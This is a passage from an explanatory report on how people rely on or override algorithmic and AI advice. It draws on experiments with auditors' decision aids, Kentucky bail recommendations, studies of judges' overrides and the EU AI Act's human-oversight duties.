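- Auditability is whether anyone monitors performance.
- Contestability is whether users can challenge what the AI produces.

The main outcome is WOA, and the researchers will also measure forecast error. The trial is due to run until December 2027, and the registry gives no results. (The registration describes itself as written before data collection, but it dates from 30 March 2026 and gives 10 January as the start of the intervention.)

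These features need separating because a team can increase reliance in two very different ways, by making the AI more accurate or by taking the blame when it is wrong. The earlier model of accepting an answer or working it out shows the difference. Suppose a user working alone would be right 70 per cent of the time, at an effort of 0.02. The AI is right in half of the hard cases and 65 per cent of the easier ones, and she can tell which kind she has. The thresholds below correspond to stakes of 0.20 in ordinary use, 2.00 if she answers for errors, and 0.06 if a team takes the blame.

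| Arrangement | AI right: hard, easier cases | Accepts the AI's answer from | AI answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 50%, 65% | 0.60 | Easier cases | 67.5% |
| User answers for errors | 50%, 65% | 0.69 | None | 70% |
| Team takes the blame | 50%, 65% | 0.37 | All | 57.5% |
| Team corrects the AI | 65%, 80% | 0.60 | All | 72.5% |

Oversight of the user lowers her reliance because her own mistakes now have worse consequences for her. Both kinds of team raise her reliance to the same level, but she makes far fewer mistakes with the team that corrects the AI. She does not get better at recognising wrong answers under any of these arrangements. Oversight of the user could instead raise her reliance if she expects more blame for overriding an approved system than for following it. Irlenbusch lists both defensive rejection and excessive conformity among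 the possible problems with accountability for AI-assisted decisions.

Dharanikota and Ilango's participants make their own forecast before they see the AI's, so following the AI won't save them that work. If they give its forecast more weight when the Analytics Team is responsible, they either expect it to be more accurate or feel safer following it. The liability condition should help to distinguish these explanations, since changing who takes the blame needn't make the forecast more accurate. The effect of contestability is harder to predict, because users might trust a system more if someone can correct it, or they might start looking for errors because they can report them. The average weight of advice (WOA) won't show whether participants get better at telling good advice from bad.

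A user who follows an AI to avoid blame also needs other people to agree that the AI is responsible. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judged people who had followed or defied advice to behave selfishly or generously. When someone had followed selfish advice, observers gave an AI adviser slightly less responsibility than a human one (average ratings of 35.7 and 37.8). But they didn't punish people less for following a human adviser than for following an AI.

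## Auditors and accountants who override decision aids

Research on auditors, who check whether a company's accounts are reliable, deals mostly with people trusting advice too little, whereas the students in the flight simulator trusted their automated monitor too much. Accounting researchers have given people decision aids, which are formulas, checklists or programs that recommend an answer but let the user decide. Many users rejected the recommendation even though it was better than their own judgment. Some of these experiments are also the main evidence that pressure can make people abandon good advice.

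### How trying to beat an aid lowers accuracy

In law, medicine and university admissions, experts tend to predict less accurately than simple formulas that use a few measurable facts. Camerer and Hogarth cite a review of nearly a hundred field studies as evidence. The formulas still make many mistakes, so a motivated professional has room to try to do better.

Suppose an aid predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans and is right in 75 of 100 cases. An auditor who always follows it will make 25 mistakes. She may accept that if nothing depends on the result, but if each mistake costs her money or damages her reputation, she has a reason to look for those 25 cases. She reads the files one by one, overrides the aid in 30 cases where something seems to contradict it, and is right in 10 of them.

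| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She follows the aid | 55 (correct) | 15 (incorrect) | 70 |
| She overrides it | 20 (incorrect) | 10 (correct) | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

She gets 55 + 10 = 65 cases right, ten fewer than if she had followed the aid every time. When there are only two possible answers, each correct override gains one right decision and each incorrect override loses one, so she needs to be right in more than half of her overrides to do better than the aid.

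She could tell wrong advice from right advice slightly better than chance, overriding 40 per cent of the wrong advice and 27 per cent of the right advice. Thirty random overrides would have left her with only 60 correct decisions. But she overrode the advice more often than such a weak ability justified.

A more accurate aid is even harder to beat. If the aid were right in 90 of 100 cases and an auditor overrode it 30 times, she would be less accurate than the aid even if she caught all ten of its mistakes, because the other 20 overrides would replace right answers with wrong ones.

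When there are more than two possible answers, she could also replace one wrong answer with another, so suspecting that the aid is wrong isn't enough reason to override it. She should override it only when her own answer is more likely to be right than the aid's in that particular case.

People who override an aid may still do better than they would without one. Hayes (2006), in *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision*, describes an experiment by Peterson and Pitz in which students used a sports team's statistics to predict how many games it had won. Students who saw a formula's prediction were more accurate than students who didn't, but less accurate than the formula.

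### Ten cents for each correct prediction

*Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986) is the best-known test of whether pay encourages people to override a decision aid. According to Camerer and Hogarth, participants saw the grades of 20 students and predicted which of them had won honours. The researchers gave them a simple formula, told them it was right 70 per cent of the time, and warned them that it would be hard to beat.

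Unpaid participants generally used the formula and got 66 per cent of their predictions right. Participants who earned 10 cents per trial tended to abandon it and got 63 per cent right. Both groups would have done better if they had always followed it.

The loss in accuracy was small: if the formula was right about 14 of the 20 students, unpaid participants were right about 13.2 on average and paid participants about 12.6. An override no better than random would reduce the number of correct predictions by 0.4 on average, so about two such overrides per person would explain the unpaid result and three or four would explain the paid one. Pay may therefore have led the typical participant to override the formula only once or twice more.

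Camerer and Hogarth think the paid group did worse because it tried harder, but point out that nobody measured effort directly. They also expect many of the experiments in which pay lowered performance to be controversial, and suggest replicating them.

In Arkes and colleagues' second task, people who were more confident in their own ability relied less on the aid. Hayes reports that Whitecotton found a similar result when people forecast company earnings. This fits the mechanism, because someone who overestimates her ability will also overestimate how many of her overrides are correct. But when Hayes tested 132 senior-level auditors on a fraud assessment, their opinion of the aid's usefulness explained their reliance on it better than their confidence did.

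### Bond ratings with and without a formula

Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, tested several kinds of pressure on one task. Participants used three numerical measures of each company's finances to predict which of four credit rating categories its bonds fell into. Some participants also had a formula's prediction.

All three kinds of pressure helped people who worked without the formula.

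| Pressure on participants without the aid | Average number of correct ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 4.64 |
| Prize for the best performers | 5.58 |
| Feedback | 5.55 |
| Written justification | 5.31 |

A prize for the top two of 51 people, worth about $121 at 1997 prices, raised the number of correct ratings by a fifth.

Pressure had the opposite effect on people who were given the formula. Hayes reports that they relied on it when they had nothing else to think about, but relied on it less when Ashton added pressures such as a prize or a requirement to justify their decisions. Camerer and Hogarth say that pay lowered accuracy in Ashton's study, as it had for Arkes and colleagues. The prize seems to have harmed people who already had a reasonable answer, though it helped those who had to work out the ratings themselves.

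Part of this may have been sensible, since a prize for beating rivals can reward people for departing from a shared forecast. *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk*, a later experiment with auditors, suggests that this prize scheme and an aid that was right only half the time help to explain Ashton's result.

Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Rivalry can't explain why people also relied less on the formula when they had to justify their decisions, and Arkes and colleagues apparently paid participants for each trial, not for beating others. Their formula was also right 70 per cent of the time. But having to justify decisions doesn't always have the same effect. In a 1992 experiment with a similar bond-rating task, also summarised by Hayes, Ashton found that requiring auditors to justify their decisions and giving them a formula each made them more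 accurate and more consistent.

### When trying harder helps

Extra effort on a judgment helps when it turns up useful information. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment by Libby and Lipe in which people studied 28 controls that an accountant might look for in a company, such as a rule that spoiled cheques are kept on file. Some earned a flat fee, while others earned 10 cents for each control they remembered and could win a bonus. Those paid per control spent about three minutes longer on the task. They recalled 12.0 controls, compared with 9.8 in the flat-fee group, because searching memory for longer can bring back more items. Extra time helped much less when participants only had to recognise the controls on a list, where the scores were 16.3 and 15.8.

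The effect of pay also depends on skill. In an experiment by Awasthi and Pratt on common errors of judgment, pay increased the time people took from 4.2 to 5.7 minutes but reduced the share who made errors only from 46 to 41 per cent. Among people who scored high on a test of perceptual skill, that share fell from 44 to 21 per cent.

In the experiments on honours and bond ratings, participants had only a few numbers about each case, and the formula probably used those numbers better than they could. Thinking harder could easily give them a reason to disagree with the formula, but it couldn't give them new evidence. An auditor may have evidence that the aid lacks. If she learns that a borrower lost its largest customer yesterday, and the aid uses only last year's accounts, she has good grounds to override it.

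Overriding helped most in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Over 100 puzzles with right advice and 100 with wrong advice, participants who had opened the chat and received the bonus and feedback gained about 37 right answers and lost about 8 by rejecting the AI's answer. They could check an answer with arithmetic, but Arkes's participants had no similar way to check which students had won honours.

Pay can also make people stick to a simple strategy. In a classic type of experiment, people repeatedly bet on which of two lights will come on. If the red light comes on at random 60 per cent of the time, they should always bet on red. Many instead bet on each light about as often as it comes on. Someone who overrides an aid about as often as she expects it to be wrong makes the same mistake. If the aid is right 75 per cent of the time and she overrides a random quarter of its answers, she will be right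 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 per cent of the time.

Siegel, Siegel and Andrews found that people bet on the more frequent light 70 per cent of the time without pay, 77 per cent with a small reward and 93 per cent with higher stakes. Camerer and Hogarth think people vary their bets because the task is boring, and that money makes them tolerate the boredom. Pay therefore doesn't always encourage people to outguess a good rule. It may do so mainly when cases have details that seem to justify an exception, and the lights had none.

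Severe penalties may add to the problem. In an experiment by Hogarth and colleagues, people learned to predict an outcome from two clues. Pay improved their accuracy when the scoring was lenient, but when errors carried heavy penalties, paid participants experimented more with their predictions and did worse overall.

People can also fail to override an aid when they should. *Decision Aids and User Behavior (1997)* examined whether people would rely on an aid they knew left out relevant features of the task. Hayes reports that the inexperienced participants, students calculating a taxpayer's liability, relied on it too much even when it was significantly inaccurate. They also learned less about the task than students without an aid, which would make it harder for them to recognise the aid's errors later.

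Some aids make it easier for users to see why they should follow a recommendation. In a study by Davis, auditors who assessed whether a company could stay in business ignored a statistical model but partly used a checklist whose scoring rule they could easily verify. *Reliance on Decision Aids (1997)* tested an expert system, a program that questioned auditors about a case and was designed to keep them engaged. According to Hayes, auditors who used it distinguished levels of fraud risk better than those who had a statistical model, who did better than those with a simple checklist or no aid. The experiment didn't test whether auditors could tell when the system was wrong.

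### The threat of a lawsuit

Auditors who make a serious mistake may face a penalty or a lawsuit. In *The Effects of Decision Consequences on Auditors' Reliance on Decision Aids*, Boatsman, Moeckel and Pei (1997) gave auditors a computerised checklist to help them assess the likelihood of management fraud and choose an audit plan. Hayes reports that the auditors tended to ignore the checklist's recommendation when the researchers introduced penalties.

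*The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* instead cites the same experiment as evidence that auditors rely more on aids when failure is costly. It also cites Arkes and colleagues for this claim, but pay made their participants rely less on the formula. That makes Hayes's account more credible, though the disagreement is still a reason not to give this experiment much weight.

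*The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* found greater reliance on a decision aid under pressure. The study tested 235 auditors (203 seniors and 32 managers) from two of the four largest accounting firms. Each reviewed a manufacturer's estimate of how much its customers owed but would never pay. Management and the company's audit committee didn't want to change the figure. The auditors recommended an adjustment, saw the advice of an aid that had been right in 8 out of 10 past cases, and could then revise their recommendation.

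The researchers varied how likely and how costly a lawsuit would be, how much time the auditors had, and how clearly the financial information was laid out.

| Pressure | Weight of advice, low | Weight of advice, high |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a lawsuit | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Time pressure | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Complexity of the task | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The average weight was 0.08 when all three pressures were low and 0.92 when all three were high. Auditors short of time have an obvious reason to follow an aid, since it saves work. The lawsuit's effect is more surprising if one expects higher stakes to make auditors trust their own judgment.

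The risk of a lawsuit, unlike a prize for accuracy, gives an auditor a reason to choose an answer she can defend. Work by Jennings and colleagues suggests that a judge or jury may treat the firm's aid as a standard of good practice, and hold an auditor more liable the further she departed from it. Following the aid can therefore protect her even if she thinks she could do better.

Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008), in *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, found that the 118 audit practitioners they studied relied more on a decision aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high and when the client's internal controls were weak. Gomaa and colleagues warn that legal pressure could lead auditors to put compliance ahead of their own judgment.

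The experiment with 235 auditors measured how far they moved toward the aid's recommendation, but not whether their judgments became more accurate. Relying more on the aid would probably help if it is as good as its record, but fear of a lawsuit could make auditors follow a poor aid just as closely. The experiment didn't vary the aid's quality, so it can't show whether legal risk affects how well auditors distinguish good aids from poor ones.

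Judging by the published statistics, the eight combinations of pressure explain an unusually large share, about 87 per cent, of the variation in how the auditors ranked on reliance. Most experiments on advice find much larger differences between people in the same situation. The effect is in the same direction as in the 2008 study, but its size needs independent confirmation.

### Working backwards to a preferred answer

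An auditor may override a decision aid because she thinks she can reach a more accurate answer. She may instead want a particular answer, such as a smaller sample because testing takes time, or an estimate that avoids an argument with the client. If her firm requires her to use the aid, she can't openly override it, but she may be able to choose inputs that produce the result she wants.

In a 1990 experiment that Hayes summarises, Kachelmeier and Messier asked auditors to decide how many items to test in a company's inventory of supplies. When the auditors had to use a prescribed formula, they first chose a sample size themselves and then worked backwards so that the formula produced it.

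An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the formula divides the recorded value of the inventory by the largest error the auditor could tolerate, then multiplies the result by a factor for how risky she thinks the account is. With inventory recorded at £2 million, a tolerable error of £100,000 and a risk factor of 3, the formula gives a sample of 60 items, but she would prefer to test 40.

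| Inputs | Tolerable error | Risk factor | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her honest assessment | £100,000 | 3 | 60 |
| She raises the tolerable error | £150,000 | 3 | 40 |
| She lowers the risk factor | £100,000 | 2 | 40 |

Both changes involve judgment, and a reviewer might accept either. The file would show that she used the formula correctly and followed its answer exactly, with no override, although the formula had no influence on her decision. If 60 seems too many, she may sincerely conclude that she was too cautious about the risk.

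Working backwards differs from defensive bolstering because the auditor can cite the aid as the reason for their position. Requiring everyone to follow the aid could therefore make the problem worse. It removes visible disagreements, which a supervisor could discuss with the auditor, and replaces them with small adjustments that are much harder to find.

A researcher could detect this by asking some auditors only for the inputs and doing the calculation herself, while having others do the calculation themselves and see the result. If the second group's inputs led to systematically smaller samples, those auditors were probably adjusting their inputs to get that result. A firm could similarly have auditors record their inputs before they see what the formula recommends.

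Preferences can also come from a supervisor. In a 2002 study by Wilks, auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. Those who knew their supervisor's view were more likely to provide evidence consistent with it (cited in Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023, *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*).

More pressure to be accurate should discourage an auditor from working backwards from her preferred answer, because she loses more if that answer is wrong. Pressure to finish on time or please the client would encourage it. If she is instead trying to beat the aid, more pressure to be accurate would probably make her more likely to override it. None of these studies tested the two motives against each other.

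### Auditors and AI estimates

AI systems now produce many of the estimates that accountants once made themselves, such as a company's future cash flow or the quality of a bank's loans. Aghazadeh and colleagues note that several studies, including a 2022 experiment by Commerford and colleagues on auditors and complex estimates, have found that people in accounting settings give less weight to advice from an algorithm than from a human. This tendency is stronger when inspectors are likely to review the audit, when people doubt their own digital skills, and when the evidence against the advice looks more objective.

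Visible mistakes seem to matter especially. In a later study by the same group, auditors who learned second-hand about a specialist's errors discounted evidence from an AI system more heavily than evidence from a human specialist. In an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on predicting the success of business-school applicants, people also lost faith in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing each make errors, even when they were paid for accuracy and when they had seen that the algorithm's errors were smaller on average.

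Aghazadeh and colleagues tested whether pressure to justify a decision strengthens this reaction. They paid 410 people recruited online a flat $1 each to estimate the value of a house they imagined owning. Half were deciding whether to sell the house, an operating decision. The others had to state its value on a business loan application, a reporting decision because an outsider will examine the figure.

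Participants gave a first estimate, then saw one from either a human estate agent or an online algorithm. Half also read that 90 per cent of the adviser's estimates were accurate to within $5,000. The advice was always 6 per cent below the participant's own first estimate.

| Adviser and decision | Weight of advice, no accuracy rate | Weight of advice, 90 per cent accuracy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estate agent, whether to sell | about 0.57 | about 0.67 |
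| Estate agent, loan application | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Algorithm, whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 |

(The figures in the first row are worked out from the averages for both advisers.)

Showing people the algorithm's accuracy rate increased their reliance on it in every case except when they used it for a loan application. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10 per cent of cases in which the algorithm is wrong. But the loan application group already gave the algorithm a high weight without seeing the accuracy rate, so there may have been less room for an increase.

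People gave the algorithm more weight on a loan application than when deciding whether to sell, slightly more if they had the accuracy rate and much more if they didn't, so pressure didn't make them abandon it. A second experiment, with 101 people, suggests why. When told to produce an accurate estimate, 63 per cent preferred the human adviser, but 54 per cent preferred the algorithm when told to produce an objective one. People who expect scrutiny may turn to an algorithm because it makes them look unbiased, much as auditors who fear a lawsuit may follow their firm's aid.

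The evidence is fairly weak. Aghazadeh and colleagues report one-tailed p-values, which are half the usual two-tailed ones. In a two-tailed test, the three-way pattern in the main experiment is barely significant (p = 0.047), and the difference between the algorithm's two rows isn't significant (p = 0.12). The loan application also created little extra pressure. Participants rated their concern about justifying their use of the advice at 3.82 out of 7 for the loan application and 3.44 for the decision to sell.

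The design also can't show whether anyone used the advice well, because the advice depended on each participant's first guess instead of the value of the house. Someone who guessed far too high and someone who guessed far too low both saw a figure 6 per cent below their own guess.

The advice was always lower, which made it unwelcome, since a homeowner would rather hear that her house is worth more whether she wants to sell it or borrow against it. A homeowner who gave the advice little weight may have distrusted the adviser or disliked the answer. The same ambiguity arises when an auditor rejects an AI estimate that contradicts a client's figure, because rejecting it also avoids a dispute. Experimenters could separate the two motives by giving some people advice that supports the answer they want and others equally accurate advice that contradicts it. People who distrust the AI should discount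 both kinds of advice, while people who want a particular answer should discount only the advice that contradicts it.

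## Rules that require a reason for departing from an algorithm

Auditors who override a good decision aid often make more mistakes than the aid does. An organisation could ban overrides, but then nobody could correct the aid when it was wrong. A milder rule lets officials override a recommendation if they write down why. Accepting a recommendation needs no explanation, so the rule makes accepting easier than overriding, whether the recommendation is good or bad.

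### What a reason costs

Suppose an official disagrees with an algorithm's recommendation in a yes-or-no case. Being right instead of wrong is worth £10 to her, and explaining an override takes £2 of her time. If she is 55 per cent likely to be right, the recommendation is 45 per cent likely to be right, so overriding it gains her only £1 on average. Overriding is worth the £2 only if she is more than 60 per cent likely to be right.

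| Cases | Chance that she is right | No reason required | Reason required for overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30% | Accepts | Accepts |
| 40 | 55% | Overrides | Accepts |
| 20 | 80% | Overrides | Overrides |
| Correct decisions | | 66 | 62 |

Here she makes four fewer correct decisions with the rule, because it discourages overrides that were slightly better than the recommendation. But if she overrates herself and is right in only 40 per cent of the middle group, she would get 60 cases right without the rule and 68 with it. She would improve because she makes fewer bad overrides, even though she is no better at spotting wrong advice.

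The effect also depends on how much she cares about being right. If being right were worth £100 to her, she would override the algorithm whenever she was more than 51 per cent likely to be right, and the rule would change nothing in this example. If it were worth £2, she would never override.

Requiring a reason for overriding an algorithm can discourage people from looking for its errors. Suppose examining a case costs a user £1 of effort and has a 20 per cent chance of revealing that the recommendation is wrong. If being right is worth £10 and she needn't explain an override, examining the case gains her £2 on average, which is more than the £1 of effort. If the explanation costs her £6, she would still correct an error she knew about, because she would be £4 better off. But examining the case now gains her only 80p on average, less than the £1 of effort, so she accepts the recommendation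 without looking.

### Four rules compared

The predictions below follow from the earlier laboratory results and the burden each rule imposes. None of the court studies in this section assigned officials to different rules, so they can't test the whole comparison.

| Rule | Effort | Level of reliance | What a later reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason required | Depends on how much she cares about the result | Depends on her confidence in herself and in the advice | How often she overrides |
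| Reason for overriding | Lower, because finding an error creates work | Higher for good and bad advice | Why she overrode, but not whether she checked what she accepted |
| Reason for either choice | More writing, and perhaps more checking | Little change if both reasons take equal work | Her stated grounds in every case |
| Own estimate recorded first | More work before she sees the advice | Probably lower | Whether the advice changed her answer |

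Requiring officials to give a reason for accepting an algorithm's assessment, as well as for departing from it, removes the incentive to accept only if both reasons are equally demanding. If "I agree with the assessment" is enough for an acceptance, the official still saves work by agreeing. A reviewer could instead ask which facts she checked and what would have changed her mind, but answering would take time in every case, including the many in which the right answer is obvious.

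If an official records her own estimate before seeing the advice, accepting the advice no longer saves her the work of forming a view. Once the outcomes are known, a reviewer can also calculate how often she followed right and wrong advice, as in the table of invented decision-makers near the start. Under the other rules, the reviewer can't distinguish an official who already agreed with the advice from one who gave up a correct answer to follow it.

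She could still defeat the purpose by entering a careless guess, much as some participants clicked "solve" for a bonus and then copied the AI's label. An agency could discourage this by checking a random sample of first estimates. It could also keep the estimates from her superiors so that she doesn't feel bound to defend them.

### What Kentucky asked of its judges

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending how judges should set bail, the conditions for releasing a person from jail before trial. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a risk score.

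Kentucky already had an algorithm that predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. The algorithm was a checklist of up to 24 points, mostly for criminal history. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. A court officer called a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail and could mention the risk level, but not the points. The judge then decided within minutes.

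The new law did not change how defendants were scored. It recommended release without a money payment for defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The officer now also had to tell the judge the defendant's risk level. According to Albright, judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

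The statute itself sounds stricter. *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), in the Kentucky Revised Statutes, says that courts "shall" release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. But it refers to the risk a defendant poses, not to an algorithm's score, so a judge could disagree with the score and still claim to follow the law. It demands written reasons only in a different situation, when a judge refuses to release someone who has earned enough credit toward bail by spending time in jail. (A later version of the statute explicitly tells judges to consider the risk assessment.)

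Another Kentucky statute from 2011 required judges to issue a written order if they refused to release a defendant without a money payment on certain drug charges. The default of release depended on the charge, not on an algorithm. Comparing how often judges refused under the two laws might show how much more a written order discourages refusal than a few spoken words do, although the defendants would also differ.

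### What changed at the cut-off

Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law took effect, judges released 32 per cent of defendants without asking for money. The new recommendation to do so covered 90 per cent. A cut-off of about 4 points, instead of 14, would have matched the judges' earlier rate.

After the change, the share of decisions that did not require money rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31 per cent. Some judges may not have heard the risk level before the law required officers to mention it, so part of the increase could come from the score instead of the recommendation.

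To separate the two, Albright compared defendants who scored just below 14 points with those who scored just above. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. But they also had a less alarming label and fewer previous felony convictions. Both differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Her first estimate of the recommendation's effect is the increase in the gap, 6.2 percentage points.

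She then used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation didn't. The gap there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had used the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases before it became compulsory. Allowing for the other 20 per cent reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 per cent of defendants with a risk score of 14 avoided money bail, so the estimated effect is an increase of roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

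Another test looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges should need little help from an algorithm to see that they are low risk, but the share of decisions that did not require money still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

These results are good evidence that recommendations influence judges who already have the prediction. The estimate at the cut-off is less certain than the overall rise, because Albright had less than three months of decisions from before the law.

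The study can't separate the effect of having to give a reason from the effect of the recommendation, because the two were introduced together. Saying a few words takes almost no time, so effort alone is unlikely to explain the change. Albright's preferred explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less costly to judges by reducing their liability, although the current abstract of her paper refers more generally to the cost of certain decisions. Judges may also have felt bound by the word "shall", or disliked having to explain themselves.

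McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) use a theoretical model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* to show that people can follow recommendations too closely when a recommendation changes how much they mind making an error. They suggest withholding advice when the algorithm is least sure of the right decision. An agency that did this would avoid creating an easy default where it would be least reliable.

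Albright measured whether judges became more lenient, but not whether they released the right people. Leniency rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants with no risk points and 10 percentage points for those with 13, so the recommendation changed decisions across the whole range of risk scores it covered.

Albright also cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl in which officials had miscalculated recommended sentences. Recommendations that were wrongly high or low still affected the sentences judges gave, so judges followed some bad advice.

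### Fading and uneven compliance

A judge who stops requiring money bail doesn't necessarily release more people, since some defendants would have paid it and gone home anyway. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose only from 63 to 67 per cent, while full compliance with the recommendations would have raised it by 37 percentage points. Some judges followed the recommendations much more closely than others, according to the brief.

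Compliance may have weakened over time. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without a payment rose by 13 points in the first months. *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* (Criminal Legal News) says that more than half of this gain had disappeared by 2016. But it adds that the law had changed by then to give judges more freedom to ignore the tool, so the decline doesn't prove that compliance would have weakened if the rule had stayed the same. Albright's data end in 2013, so they mostly cover the early response.

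Judges also overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk, according to Albright's slides on her Kentucky research. Criminal Legal News quotes the legal scholar Megan Stevenson as saying that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

Some of this difference could reflect facts that the score left out. The court data Albright used don't record what judges and officers discussed, and a reason such as "flight risk" would hardly help a reviewer find out. Reviewers can use a reason rule to detect uneven treatment only if the reasons are specific enough to compare across similar cases.

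### Were the overrides right?

If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this problem in a large city in the eastern United States, where the court assigned judges to cases almost at random. Lenient judges often released defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and these defendants' behaviour after release helped the researchers estimate how similar defendants who stayed in jail would have behaved if released.

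They then compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Matching the share matters because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, even if she is worse at choosing whom to release.

The judges could override the algorithm for any reason. They rejected about 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain, which came to 18 per cent of all its recommendations. These overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than choosing at random.

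Most of these judges resemble the official in the earlier example who overrates herself, so a rule that discouraged their overrides would probably have reduced misconduct. But it could also have stopped the best judges from making useful corrections. Angelova and colleagues conclude that a single oversight policy may not suit everyone.

Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records, so a reviewer couldn't find the best judges by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts such as an address in another state. They also detained more low-risk people after a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

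In a survey, skilled judges said they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while the others said they put more weight on demographic factors such as race. This suggests that stated reasons can contain useful information, especially if a reviewer can compare them with outcomes. But judges might describe their reasons differently if they knew they would be reviewed.

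The city had a stricter rule for court staff, who could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Staff and judges had different jobs and powers, so the staff's lower rate can't be attributed to the approval rule alone. The direction of their overrides suggests that a bias toward caution can persist even when overrides need approval.

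More public scrutiny doesn't seem to make judges better at deciding when to follow an algorithm's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

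Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on algorithms in criminal courts and concluded that the algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They found that overrides are frequent but that there is little evidence on when overrides improve decisions. Their review is not exhaustive, and most of the research comes from the United States.

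### Recommendations in immigration enforcement

Outside the courts, removing a recommendation may have had a large effect at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Albright cites Hausman (2024), which found that release rates fell by half after the agency's algorithm stopped recommending release. But the agency changed the underlying predictions at the same time, so the study, unlike the Kentucky data, can't isolate the effect of removing the recommendation.

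Britain's Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend immigration cases for action. The Home Office told the data regulator, the ICO, that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either. The lack of targets doesn't show whether rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed by the campaign group Privacy International in August 2025, challenges the use of migrants' data in IPIC and a second tool.

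### Oversight duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not require a reason for each override. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system automatically. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

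According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 changed when the duties for high-risk systems begin. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including many in policing, migration and the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

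These duties don't yet apply, so nobody can have measured their effect on reliance in practice. The nearest evidence is the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, in which neither a legal duty to check the dashboard nor a warning that such systems make errors clearly improved people's choices. The warning resembles Article 14's provision on automation bias more closely than the duty does.

Article 14 contains a warning to overseers about relying on a system too much, but none about rejecting good advice. The warning could help people who accept all of a system's advice, but it would do little for judges like those studied by Angelova and colleagues, who already felt free to override the algorithm and usually made worse decisions when they did.

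*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that even rules requiring "meaningful" oversight are unlikely to protect people from harmful algorithms. Policymakers reject rubber-stamping but give no standard for judging whether oversight is meaningful, and people tend to focus on the factors an algorithm emphasises. An agency could set a standard by recording its officials' first estimates for a sample of cases and checking whether they correct more of the algorithm's errors than they introduce. It would still have to work out what would have happened if it had released or accepted the people it detained or refused, a problem that random assignment of judges helped to solve.

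## What the experiments can say about senior officials

Suppose a foreign minister helped negotiate a ceasefire and told parliament that she expects it to hold. Privately, she gives it a 60 per cent chance of lasting six months. An AI system puts the chance at 35 per cent. She must decide how far to revise her estimate, and whether to pay for keeping peacekeepers and relief supplies in the area in case the fighting resumes.

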